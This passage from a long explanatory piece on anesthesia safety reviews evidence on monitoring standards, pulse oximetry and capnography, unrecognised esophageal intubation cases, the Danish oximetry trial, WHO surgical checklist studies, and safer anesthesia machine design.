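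Pierce's figures suggest that injuries became less severe. In a study of claims from the 1970s, anesthesia accounted for about 3.5 percent of claims and 11 percent of the cost, so the average anesthesia claim cost about three times the overall average. At St. Paul in 1989, anesthesia still accounted for 3.5 percent of claims but only 3.6 percent of the cost. The comparison is rough because the earlier study was not limited to St. Paul's clients.

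The Massachusetts Joint Underwriting Association's claims provide the closest thing to a comparison group. Turpin reports that the association averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen before its monitoring program began in July 1987. It received six more in the second half of that year, none against anesthesiologists who had joined the program. It received no claims for these injuries between January 1988 and March 1989.

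These numbers are encouraging, but the doctors who joined may already have been more careful than those who didn't. The drop also came suspiciously early, since some claims made in 1988 would normally have involved patients injured before the program began. Pierce gives a much higher starting figure of 27 major claims of this kind in the 18 months before the end of 1986, or 18 a year, which is more than twice Turpin's average.

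Duncan and Cohen also objected that if the catastrophes that accounted for 88 percent of payouts had almost disappeared, premiums should have too. This is not very persuasive, because insurers also have to cover smaller claims, old injuries and their own running costs, and they may wait several years before trusting a good record.

The more serious difficulty is that anesthesia was changing in several ways at once. In an editorial printed just before Eichhorn's study, the anesthesiologist F. K. Orkin questioned the case for practice standards, asking in the title whether they were "the Midas touch or the emperor's new clothes". Islam and Auerbach cite him for the view that better training and safer drugs had helped patients as much as monitoring standards had. According to his figures, cited by Duncan and Cohen, graduates of North American medical schools filled 52 percent of American residency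 positions in anesthesia in the 1970s and 91 percent in 1988. These figures show that the specialty was attracting different trainees, but they don't show that those trainees were safer doctors.

Pierce acknowledged most of these rival explanations and said the precise causes might never be known. He still believed that standards and monitors deserved considerable credit. That seems reasonable, because the standards required alarms and constant monitoring for the kinds of failure that had been injuring patients. But we cannot determine from the data how many accidents the standards prevented.

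### From Harvard to the rest of the world

Pierce had started the ASA's standards committee because he worried about deaths from undetected esophageal intubation. Burton Epstein chaired it, and Eichhorn, its secretary, brought the unpublished Harvard standards as an example. The organizers feared that doctors would dislike being told what to do, but the ASA's delegates passed the resolution easily in October 1986.

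The committee expected to require pulse oximetry once the devices were widely available, and did so in the first revision in 1989. Capnography became mandatory later. An independent group wrote international standards, which the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists adopted in 1992.

The APSF helped mainly by publicizing the standards. Its newsletter printed the Harvard standards in March 1986, put the ASA's version on the front page in 1987, and reported which insurers were offering discounts. Eichhorn edited the newsletter, helped write both sets of standards, and published the main study of their effects. He knew the subject unusually well, but he was hardly a neutral judge of whether the standards had worked.

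Eichhorn thinks the ASA is very unlikely to issue new standards of this kind, partly because of the legal consequences. The ASA now searches the literature exhaustively and has statisticians review the evidence before recommending a practice. The 1986 standards, which Islam and Auerbach say had "only speculative evidence" behind them, might not have passed such a review.

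## Did pulse oximetry and capnography save lives?

Pulse oximetry and capnography probably saved lives, but nobody has measured how many. The largest trial of oximetry found no reduction in deaths, though it was far too small to detect a plausible fall in deaths caused by anesthesia. The best reason to think the monitors save lives is that they reveal certain potentially fatal mistakes while the anesthetist still has time to correct them.

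### How an oximeter works

Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, lets most red light through when it is carrying oxygen. When it gives up the oxygen, it changes color, absorbing much more red light and somewhat less infrared. A pulse oximeter shines both kinds of light through a finger and measures how much of each reaches the other side.

Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb most of the light, and the amount they absorb hardly changes from one moment to the next. But each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light reaching the sensor dips slightly. The size of the dip depends mostly on the arterial blood. For each color, the device divides the dip by the average amount of light, and then it divides the red result by the infrared one:

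*R* = (red dip / average red) / (infrared dip / average infrared)

Tissue scatters light in complicated ways, so manufacturers cannot calculate the saturation accurately from physics alone. Instead, they have healthy volunteers breathe less and less oxygen, measure the saturation of their arterial blood in a laboratory, and record *R* each time. A common approximation to the resulting calibration curve is

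saturation ≈ 110 − 25*R* percent.

If the red light dips by 1 percent and the infrared by 2 percent, *R* is 0.5 and the saturation is about 97.5 percent, which is normal. If both dip by 1 percent, *R* is 1 and the saturation is 85 percent. Doctors usually define hypoxemia, or too little oxygen in the blood, as a saturation below 90 percent.

### How a capnograph works

Carbon dioxide absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so most capnographs measure the gas by shining infrared light through it. *Evaluation of real-time tracheal ultrasound versus colorimetric capnography* describes mainstream devices, which measure the gas inside the breathing circuit, and sidestream devices, which draw out a sample and analyze it elsewhere.

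The screen shows the carbon dioxide level over time. The line stays near zero while the patient inhales, rises steeply as gas from deep in the lungs reaches the sensor, levels off, and drops at the next breath. If the tube is in the esophagus, the line is flat or shows a few small bumps that soon fade, because the stomach may hold a little carbon dioxide but gets no steady supply from the blood.

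To conclude that a tube is in the windpipe, the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Sustained Exhaled CO2* requires a level that:

- rises as the patient exhales and falls as the patient inhales;
- stays the same or increases over at least seven breaths;
- peaks more than 1 kilopascal above the baseline, or about 1 percent of the gas at normal pressure;
- makes sense for the patient's condition.

At 12 breaths a minute, seven breaths take 35 seconds.

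### A tube in the wrong place

Glenda Logsdail, a healthy 61-year-old, needed an emergency operation for appendicitis at Milton Keynes University Hospital in England in August 2020. The coroner's *Glenda Logsdail Prevention of future deaths report* (Cummings, 2021) describes what happened. Logsdail breathed oxygen before the anesthetic to build up a reserve. A theatre practitioner then tried and failed to insert the breathing tube, which used up about a minute of that reserve. The consultant anesthetist tried next and put the tube in her esophagus without realizing it.

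Three minutes later she was profoundly short of oxygen, according to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation*. Her heart stopped at 15:00. A second consultant put a tube in the right place at 15:11. Her heart soon started again, but she had irreversible brain damage and died five days after the operation. *Inquest returns verdict of neglect after basic error missed* (2021), published by 1 Crown Office Row, the chambers of the family's barrister, puts the whole delay at 15 minutes.

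A capnograph was running throughout. The table shows roughly what an anesthetist could learn from each monitor after such a mistake. The three-minute mark comes from Logsdail's case, and the other times are approximate.

| Time since the tube went in | No monitor | Oximeter only | Capnograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 35 seconds | Breath sounds may be misleading | Saturation still normal | Flat or fading line, so the tube should come out |
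| 1–2 minutes | Often no clear sign | Saturation normal or starting to fall | Time to give oxygen by mask or replace the tube |
| About 3 minutes | Skin may look blue | Low saturation, but the cause is unclear | If the anesthetist has acted, the patient is receiving oxygen |
| Later | The heart slows and stops | Survival depends on whether anyone suspects the tube | Line still flat if nobody has acted |

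Breathing oxygen before anesthesia makes patients safer, but it also delays the oximeter's warning. Afterward, an adult's lungs might hold about two liters of oxygen. The body uses roughly a quarter of a liter a minute, so in ideal conditions this would last about eight minutes without a breath. Lungs filled with ordinary air hold closer to half a liter, enough for about two minutes. Infection, obesity or a failed first attempt at intubation can shorten these times considerably.

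A low saturation also has many possible causes. Logsdail's anesthetist decided she was having a severe allergic reaction and kept treating it even though she did not improve. He might not have found his mistake with the usual bedside checks. *Esophageal Intubation of an Infant* (Anderson, Sunga and Sadosty, 2015) describes a baby who had breath sounds on both sides of the chest and condensation in the tube, although the tube was in the esophagus. Even a simple detector that changes color in carbon dioxide suggested that the tube was in the right place, but that detector does not trace each breath as a capnograph does.

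If someone acts on the capnograph within a minute or two, a healthy patient should survive. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Joseph Parker*, a report on the death of an 18-year-old after the same mistake, concludes that replacing the tube would have kept his lack of oxygen brief and prevented his death. This reasoning does not require a trial, because the misplaced tube delivers no oxygen to the lungs and the remedy is to move it. Trials can show how often such rescues happen and whether the monitors also prevent less obvious harm.

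### The Danish trial

In 1993, Jakob Trier Møller and colleagues published the largest trial of pulse oximetry, which included 20,802 surgical patients at five Danish anesthesia departments. About half had an oximeter in the operating room and the recovery room. For planned surgery, the researchers randomly decided which operating rooms would use oximeters. For emergencies, they drew an envelope from a stack. The anesthetists knew which patients had oximeters because they had to respond to the readings, but the staff who later assessed complications did not.

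Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) give the results in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses evidence from medical trials:

| | Oximeter | No oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,312 | 10,490 |
| Hypoxemia detected | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| At least one complication after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly related to anesthesia | 3 | 4 |

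Oximeters made staff about 19 times as likely to detect hypoxemia, and there is no reason to think they made hypoxemia more common. If it was at least as common in patients without oximeters, staff missed about 19 of every 20 cases in that group.

To find out whether oximeters reduce hypoxemia as well as detect it, researchers have to put one on every patient and hide some of the readings. Møller's group did this in a smaller trial and found that hypoxemia in the recovery room was 1.5 to 3 times as common when the staff could not see the display. Cote, Rolf and Liu (1991) found a similar benefit in *A single-blind study of combined pulse oximetry and capnography in children*. Major drops in saturation affected 12 children when the anesthetists could see the oximeter and 31 when they could not. Hiding the capnograph made no difference, though a study like this would probably include too few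 misplaced breathing tubes to test the capnograph's main use, which is detecting them.

The Danish anesthetists acted on what they learned from the oximeters. They ordered extra oxygen for 13.3 percent of the patients with oximeters on leaving the recovery room, compared with 3.5 percent of the others. They also diagnosed a shortage of blood to the heart muscle (myocardial ischemia) during surgery in 12 patients with oximeters and 26 without. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference in a single comparison, but the researchers compared many outcomes, and some were likely to differ by chance.

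None of this reduced the overall rate of complications. Yet 18 percent of the anesthetists said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80 percent felt more secure with one. The 18 percent could not know what would have happened without the oximeter, but they may have been right, since rescuing a few patients among thousands would hardly change the overall rate.

The Cochrane review covers five trials with 22,992 patients, about nine-tenths of them from the Danish trial. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that oximetry detects hypoxemia, but they found "no evidence that pulse oximetry affects the outcome of anaesthesia for patients" and called its value questionable. In their summary for the public, they wrote that it does not reduce the risk of dying after anesthesia, a stronger claim that the trials are too small to support.

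### How many patients would a trial need?

Suppose that anesthesia kills 1 in 10,000 patients without oximeters, and that oximeters halve this rate. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

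where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, the bracket is almost exactly 0.00015, so

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000.

The whole trial would need about 940,000 patients, or 45 times as many as the Danish one. Even then, the expected number of anesthetic deaths would be only about 47 without oximeters and 24 with them. At the same rates, a trial the size of the Danish one would have, on average, about one anesthetic death without oximeters and half a death with them.

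Møller had made similar calculations. In 1992 he told a conference, according to Cooper, that a trial would need half a million patients to test the effect of oximeters on heart attacks and more than a million to test their effect on deaths to which anesthesia contributed. He assumed that oximeters reduce these events by a quarter, and wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting that reduction.

We can therefore learn almost nothing from the seven deaths possibly related to anesthesia. Three occurred in one group and four in the other, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in risk runs from a reduction of almost 90 percent to a more than fourfold increase. The hospital death rates do not help much either. About 200 in every 20,000 patients died of all causes, so preventing one anesthetic death among them would have lowered the total by half of one percent.

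The trial is much more informative about common complications. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the complication rate from 9.5 to 8 percent, so it would probably have found a large benefit. Pedersen and colleagues infer that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory probably makes little difference to the outcome. That seems reasonable for well-staffed Danish hospitals, where anesthetists without an oximeter still treated any hypoxemia they noticed. The inference does not cover patients who get no oxygen for ten minutes.

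Oximetry may help patients at higher risk. In a trial of 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery, eight with continuous oximetry returned to intensive care because of lung problems, compared with 27 whom nurses checked only as needed. But the total number of transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups, and 14 patients died in each.

Oximeters may also matter more where hospitals have fewer staff and less equipment. *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems*, a review of surgical care in Africa, links continuous oximetry to earlier treatment and fewer complications, but describes the evidence as biased. Hospitals that can afford oximeters may well provide better care in other ways. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* points out that before-and-after studies have a similar weakness because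 other things change over time. It adds that no randomized trial is large enough to measure the effect on deaths.

Such a trial will probably never happen. Islam and Auerbach suggested that the benefit might be too small for any feasible study to detect. Anesthetists are also unlikely to give up a monitor that professional standards require and most of them trust.

### Two readings of the malpractice files

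Malpractice files include many more disasters than a trial can, but studies of them have reached conflicting conclusions. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, John Tinker and colleagues examined 1,097 claims with enough information to judge whether additional monitors could have prevented the injury. The reviewers thought they could have in 31.5 percent of cases, and that an oximeter and a capnograph together could have prevented 93 percent of those injuries. On the insurers' severity scale from 0 to 9, the injuries judged preventable had a median of 9, which means death, compared with 5 for the rest.

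Frederick Cheney and colleagues returned to the malpractice data in 2006 and found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen substantially, but that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of oximetry and capnography. It had started before the monitors became common and did not noticeably speed up afterwards.

If Tinker's reviewers were right, the share of claims for death or brain damage should have fallen noticeably within the few years in which hospitals bought the monitors. For example, if 50 of 100 claims were for death or brain damage, and the monitors prevented 30 of those injuries while nothing else changed, the share would fall from 50 percent to 29 percent (20 of the remaining 70 claims).

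One explanation is that hindsight made Tinker's reviewers too optimistic, because they could assume the anesthetist would have noticed the monitor and responded correctly. Cooper describes a related study in which reviewers often disagreed about whether a monitor would have prevented a particular injury.

Cheney's result has a different weakness, because the share of severe claims depends on how many people sue over minor injuries. The monitors could also have prevented one kind of severe injury without changing the overall trend much. Esophageal intubation, the accident that capnography should prevent, accounted for 3 to 8 percent of claims before 1990 and 1 to 2 percent between 1990 and 2013, according to *Ex vivo investigation of a smart endotracheal tube for identifying esophageal intubation*. These figures are also shares of claims, but a general change in lawsuits would less easily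 explain such a large drop in one kind of accident.

According to Cooper, a monitor gave the first warning in 33 percent of the first 500 Australian incident reports, 41 percent of the next 500, and 45 percent of the 500 after that. When a monitor gave the first warning, it was the oximeter 70 percent of the time. Some of these patients would have recovered without the warning, and in other cases the anesthetist would have noticed the problem a little later.

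Together, the claims and incident reports support a real but uncertain benefit. Tinker's 31.5 percent probably overestimates the share of injuries that monitors prevent in practice, and Cheney's result is too indirect to show that they prevent none.

### When the oximeter is wrong

Oximeters are more likely to overestimate the saturation of patients with darker skin. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the same amount of light throughout the heartbeat, so its effect should cancel out when the device divides the dip by the average, but it does not cancel out completely. Calibration can add to the error if few of the volunteers have dark skin. If the screen shows 92 percent when the true value is 87, the patient has hypoxemia and the anesthetist may not know. The Danish trial could hardly have revealed this problem, since few patients in Denmark at the time had dark skin.

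In draft guidance published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers test medical oximeters on more people and across a wider range of skin tones. Such guidance is not legally binding, even when final, and better tests of new models do not correct the oximeters hospitals already own.

Standard oximeters also cannot identify hemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide, although newer models that use more colors of light can, according to *Pulse Oximetry*, a review of the device's use around surgery. Staff can also learn to ignore a monitor if its alarm sounds too often. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care units in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72 percent of alarms led to no change in treatment.

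### When nobody acts on the capnograph

Cummings found no evidence that anyone had checked for a carbon dioxide trace as Logsdail deteriorated, although her death is sometimes described as a case of a misread capnograph. *Why does oesophageal intubation still go unrecognised?*, a note to a podcast about a coroner's case of this kind, also blames a failure to check rather than a misread flat line. There was also some confusion over the monitors. The Association of Anaesthetists says that one anesthetist mistook the airway pressure curve for the carbon dioxide trace. The Jersey Evening Post reported that a junior doctor told the inquest she had missed the flat line because she was looking at the wrong monitor.

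Cummings thought the consultant's certainty about an allergic reaction had made it harder for his colleagues to consider anything else. Several of them could see that Logsdail was turning blue, but the hierarchy in the room discouraged them from speaking up. Cummings also criticized the hospital for using different screen layouts in different rooms.

An Australian inquest in January 2026 found that clinicians in a fatal case had mistaken another breathing curve on the screen for the carbon dioxide trace. *Airway management in critically ill patients* reports that in intensive care, where intubation is riskier, a capnograph was in use in almost 70 percent of the esophageal intubations in an international study. That figure includes mistakes that staff corrected in time, so it does not measure how often they ignored the monitor.

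When the heart stops, chest compressions usually move enough blood through the lungs to produce some exhaled carbon dioxide, but some anesthetists wrongly believed that the trace always goes flat. In 2018 the Royal College of Anaesthetists started a campaign with the slogan "No Trace = Wrong Place" to correct this. Neither the consultant who anesthetized Logsdail nor the person who wrote up the hospital's investigation had heard of the campaign before she died.

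The slogan also covers only a completely flat line. SALG's *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation (again)*, a statement from British anesthesia organizations, notes that some patients with a tube in the esophagus had a weak, abnormal trace. For this reason, *Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation* (Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) proposed the stricter test of sustained exhaled carbon dioxide. Under this test, staff should remove the tube if they cannot restore an adequate trace in time.

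Applying that rule mechanically could also be dangerous, because a blocked tube or severe spasm of the airways can flatten the trace even when the tube is in the windpipe. *In Response* (El-Boghdadly and Pandit, 2025) discusses a report in which staff apparently removed a correctly placed tube because there was no trace, and the patient died, though it acknowledges that the report contains little detail. *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement* describes the opposite problem, a tube outside the windpipe that produced a trace for three breaths. Requiring seven breaths should catch some of these cases, but may not catch all of them.

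Unrecognized esophageal intubation has become rare but still happens. One British national audit received nine reports of it, four of them during anesthesia. A later audit received six during anesthesia, and four of those patients had a cardiac arrest. The audits collected cases differently, so the numbers do not establish a trend, but the Royal College of Anaesthetists sees evidence that "we are not winning" against these accidents.

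The Association of Anaesthetists now favors changes that depend less on one person's attention. Manufacturers could put the carbon dioxide trace in the same place and color on every screen. A camera on the instrument that holds the throat open would let the whole team see where the tube goes. The anesthetist and an assistant could then both confirm aloud that the tube has passed between the vocal cords and that the capnograph shows a trace.

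## Do surgical checklists save lives?

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, launched in 2008, also requires surgical teams to confirm safety steps aloud. Hospitals around the world adopted it after a study in which deaths following surgery fell by almost half. Results from later studies vary, partly because a hospital can adopt a checklist without its staff carrying it out.

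### Three pauses

The checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in the operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, describe what the team has to confirm:

| Pause | Mainly about anesthesia | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign in**, before anesthesia | Pulse oximeter attached and working; known allergies; airway and risk of inhaling stomach contents assessed, with equipment and help available; drips and fluids ready if heavy bleeding is likely | Patient's identity, operation, site and consent; site marked |
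| **Time out**, before the first cut | Anesthetist's concerns about this patient | Everyone's name and role; identity, site and operation again; surgeon's and nurses' concerns; antibiotics given within the past hour; scans on display |
| **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the room | Concerns about recovery, reviewed with the surgeon and nurse | Operation recorded; sponges, needles and instruments counted; specimens labeled; equipment problems |

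Most of these steps were already normal practice, and the checklist is meant to catch any that someone forgets. For example, a surgeon may assume that the ward gave the antibiotics, while the ward assumes that the operating room will. The airway item makes the team find the right equipment before the patient stops breathing. Anesthetists check the anesthesia machine in a separate, longer routine. The introductions are meant to get people talking, because a nurse who has already spoken to the surgeon may find it easier to speak up when something looks wrong.

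### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms for the study. A trained data collector followed patients until they left the hospital or for 30 days, whichever came first. The researchers then told each hospital where its care fell short, the hospital introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and data collection began again.

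After the checklist was introduced, deaths fell from 1.5 percent of 3,733 patients to 0.8 percent of 3,955, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11 to 7 percent. Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance, although only about 60 patients died before and 30 after. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent, but the fall in deaths from 0.9 to 0.6 percent was not statistically significant.

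Better-timed antibiotics probably explain part of the improvement. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Without that hospital, the overall complication rate would still have fallen from about 10 to 7 percent. The anesthesia steps mostly changed less. Oximeter use rose from 94 to 97 percent of patients after the checklist was introduced, and airway assessment rose from 64 to 77 percent.

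The results at another hospital, in a rich country, are harder to explain. Both before and after the checklist was introduced, staff there took all six of the tracked safety steps in 94 percent of operations. Yet the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7 percent. The briefings and introductions may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how well teams did them. Staff may also have done better work because they knew someone was studying them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the staff presumably knew about the study either way.

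The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines set up national checklist programs without waiting for a second study, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Atul Gawande, the first study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklist.

### What happened in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. This allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, to study nearly every surgical hospital in the province. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared three months before the checklist with three months after it, leaving out the three months on either side of its introduction.

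After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71 percent in 109,341 operations before the checklist was introduced and 0.65 percent in 106,370 operations afterwards. The complication rate fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklist may still have saved some lives. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, so the study rules out anything close to a halving of deaths but not a smaller benefit. If the checklist caused the drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, it prevented about one death per 1,700 operations, which would be well worth the few minutes it takes. The result for complications leaves room for a reduction of at most about 10 percent, but Urbach and colleagues took their data on complications from administrative records, which are less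 reliable than patients' charts.

Supporters of the checklist criticized the study in a response published by Longwoods. The group, which included two of the eight-hospital study's researchers, said they were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions" and feared that patients would suffer.

### The Norwegian trial

A randomized trial would separate the checklist's effect from other changes in the hospital, but a team that uses the checklist for one patient can't easily forget it when treating the next. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) raises this objection to a trial in India that randomized 700 individual patients. The trial found that deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell, but the total complication rate did not.

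Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), instead randomized whole departments using a stepped-wedge design, in which every department starts without the checklist and they adopt it one after another in random order. For much of such a trial, only some departments have the checklist, which helps researchers distinguish its effect from a general improvement over time. This trial included five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals. After three months of ordinary care, another specialty adopted the checklist every three or four weeks.

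Complications followed 19.9 percent of 2,212 operations without the checklist and 12.4 percent of 3,083 operations after its introduction. The paper's main figure is 11.5 percent because it covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts. The 12.4 percent figure is fairer, since teams may skip the checklist for reasons that also affect the patient's risk. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but this difference could easily be chance, and the comparison also leaves out operations with incomplete checklists.

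The two groups of patients were quite different. Orthopedics adopted the checklist first, so it accounted for 55 percent of the operations with the checklist and 33 percent of those without it. Orthopedic patients have far fewer complications than heart and lung patients, but the result held when Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, health and several other differences.

A more serious weakness is that the trial randomized only five specialties. Operations in the same department share surgeons, wards and habits of recording complications, and the researchers did not calculate how much this reduced the information in their data. The real uncertainty is probably greater than the published confidence intervals indicate. Pneumonia and urinary infections also both fell by about half, which is odd because no item on the checklist deals with either one directly. Better teamwork might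 prevent many kinds of complication, but an unnoticed difference between the groups could produce the same pattern.

### Did the teams really do it?

The Norwegian and Ontario results could both be right if Ontario's staff often ticked the boxes without doing the checks. By their own reports, the province's hospitals used the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) describes an editorial in which the Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted such figures.

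Video recordings suggest that records can overstate how much of the checklist surgical teams complete. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot* (2025) compared recordings of 45 gynecological operations with the patients' records. The teams made the checklist's first two pauses in every operation and the third in 80 percent. The records marked 89 percent of the checklist items as completed, but the recordings showed only 47 percent. The study covers a single operating room, and we don't know whether recordings in Ontario would have shown a similar gap.

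A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a checklist reduces deaths by a third when a team uses it properly and does nothing otherwise. If teams use it properly in a third of operations, total deaths fall by

1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 11%.

The estimate from Ontario was a reduction of about 9 percent, with a confidence interval that included zero. This is consistent with a good checklist that most teams used badly, but also with a checklist that does nothing. Any disappointing result can be blamed on poor compliance unless someone has watched the operations, and few researchers have. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) found little published research on how teams complete the checklist.

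Comparing patients who had the full checklist with those who did not does not solve the problem. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations. After its introduction, the odds of death were 77 percent lower than before for patients whose teams fully completed it and 57 percent higher for patients whose teams did not use it at all. A checklist is unlikely to prevent three-quarters of deaths. More likely, staff skipped it when a patient was too ill to wait. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of 50 patients at a neurosurgical center in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38 percent of emergency operations.

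Better training might get more teams to use the checklist properly. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a program in which they adapted the checklist to local needs, tested it on a small scale, and had people observe and coach the teams. According to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, their 30-day death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013. Infection Control Today's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop* reports that the rate at the state's other 44 hospitals rose from 3.5 to 3.71 percent. This is encouraging, but hospitals that complete such a program may also be better at improving their care in other ways. Ontario did not require team training, though 97 of its 101 hospitals said they had used a special program to introduce the checklist.

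### Other explanations

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) notes that their rates before the checklist were already similar to the rates hospitals in earlier studies reached with it. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports that the odds of death fell by almost 30 percent at a Chilean hospital. It too suggests that the benefit depends on the existing standard of care.

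But Ontario's low rates partly reflect the kinds of surgery studied. About 61 percent of the operations were day surgery, and one in five was on the eye. Among patients admitted to the hospital, the death rate before the checklist was introduced was 1.71 percent. That was almost twice the pre-checklist rate at the rich-country hospitals in the eight-hospital study, though Ontario's figure includes deaths after discharge. Norway's hospitals were also well funded, and complications there fell sharply.

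Improvement already under way is a poor explanation for the eight-hospital result, because deaths around surgery have fallen by perhaps 5 percent a year over several decades and Haynes and colleagues finished their study in less than a year. Trends are a bigger problem in longer studies. Deaths after surgery fell sharply in Scotland, but hospitals there introduced the checklist together with other safety measures, according to Infection Control Today's *Post-surgical hospital deaths decline after launch*. In Ontario, a general improvement would have made the checklist look better than it was, so the lack of a clear benefit there is stronger evidence against the checklist.

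Chance can also mislead readers when only favorable results are published. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six of 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about five hospitals would show a significant change even if the checklist did nothing. If only the six hospitals where complications fell had published their results, readers would have seen six studies in favor of the checklist and none against.

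Pooling the published studies does not remove this bias. *Safety of surgery* (2024) found that meta-analyses consistently link the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but rated confidence in their results as critically low. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) judged many of the underlying studies to have an unclear or high risk of bias.

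The checklist probably prevents some complications when teams take it seriously, and the Norwegian trial is the best evidence for this. The evidence that it prevents deaths is weaker, and requiring hospitals to adopt it seems to achieve little by itself. Norwegian researchers have since begun another stepped-wedge trial, of a checklist that patients complete themselves. It was still in progress when *Surgical patients’ experiences with the Patients’ Safety Checklist (PASC)* (2025) reported interviews with 31 of the participants.

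### The checklist and anesthetic deaths

The WHO checklist can't explain most of the fall in anesthetic deaths, which came before the checklist was introduced in 2008. Even if it saves many lives, most of the deaths it prevents would have little to do with anesthesia. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell by about 7,000 per million patients. Bainbridge and colleagues found that anesthesia contributed to 467 deaths per million in poorer countries in the 1990s and 2000s, and to far fewer in richer ones. Even at the higher rate, preventing all of those deaths would account for less than a tenth of the drop.

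## What part did equipment, drugs and training play?

The monitoring standards of 1985 and 1986 came too late to explain most of the fall in anesthetic deaths. In Bainbridge and colleagues' figures, the rate had already dropped nearly sevenfold by the 1970s and 1980s. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, manufacturers redesigned the anesthesia machine, newer drugs replaced ether and chloroform, and hospitals hired trained specialists and opened recovery rooms. Together these changes probably prevented more deaths than the standards did, but nobody has measured how many each prevented.

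### Safer machines

An anesthesia machine mixes oxygen with other gases, adds anesthetic vapor, and delivers the mixture to the patient. On early machines, a cylinder of nitrous oxide (a weak anesthetic gas) fit where the oxygen cylinder belonged. If someone attached one there by mistake, the patient got no oxygen even though the oxygen flowmeter showed a normal flow.

The pin index system, which manufacturers adopted in the early 1950s, removed this error. Each cylinder's valve has two holes whose position depends on the gas, and the machine has matching pins, so a nitrous oxide cylinder will not fit over the oxygen pins. Hoses for different gases have different connectors for the same reason. Gaba calls the connectors a classic example of an engineered safety device, one that physically prevents an error. According to *A Brief History of the Patient Safety Movement in Anaesthesia*, pin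 indexing took a century to arrive. The pins don't protect against a supplier filling an oxygen cylinder with the wrong gas or a plumber crossing two pipes behind the wall, but an oxygen analyzer can detect both mistakes.

Even with the right cylinders in place, an anesthetist could turn off the oxygen and leave the nitrous oxide running, because a separate knob controlled each gas. Proportioning devices link the two controls, typically so that oxygen makes up at least a quarter of the mixture. If nitrous oxide is flowing at 3 liters a minute and oxygen at 1, turning the oxygen down also reduces the nitrous oxide.

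The most common incident in Cooper's interviews was a hose coming off. A disconnection alarm alerts the anesthetist when this happens, but doesn't prevent it. The ventilator raises the pressure in the hoses with every breath, and the alarm sounds if the pressure stays too low for several seconds. It can fail to sound if, for example, a pillow blocks the loose end and keeps the pressure up.

Gravenstein observed that a "divine anesthetist" who never made mistakes could manage without most of these features. He also noted that manufacturers had introduced many of them without any urging from doctors.

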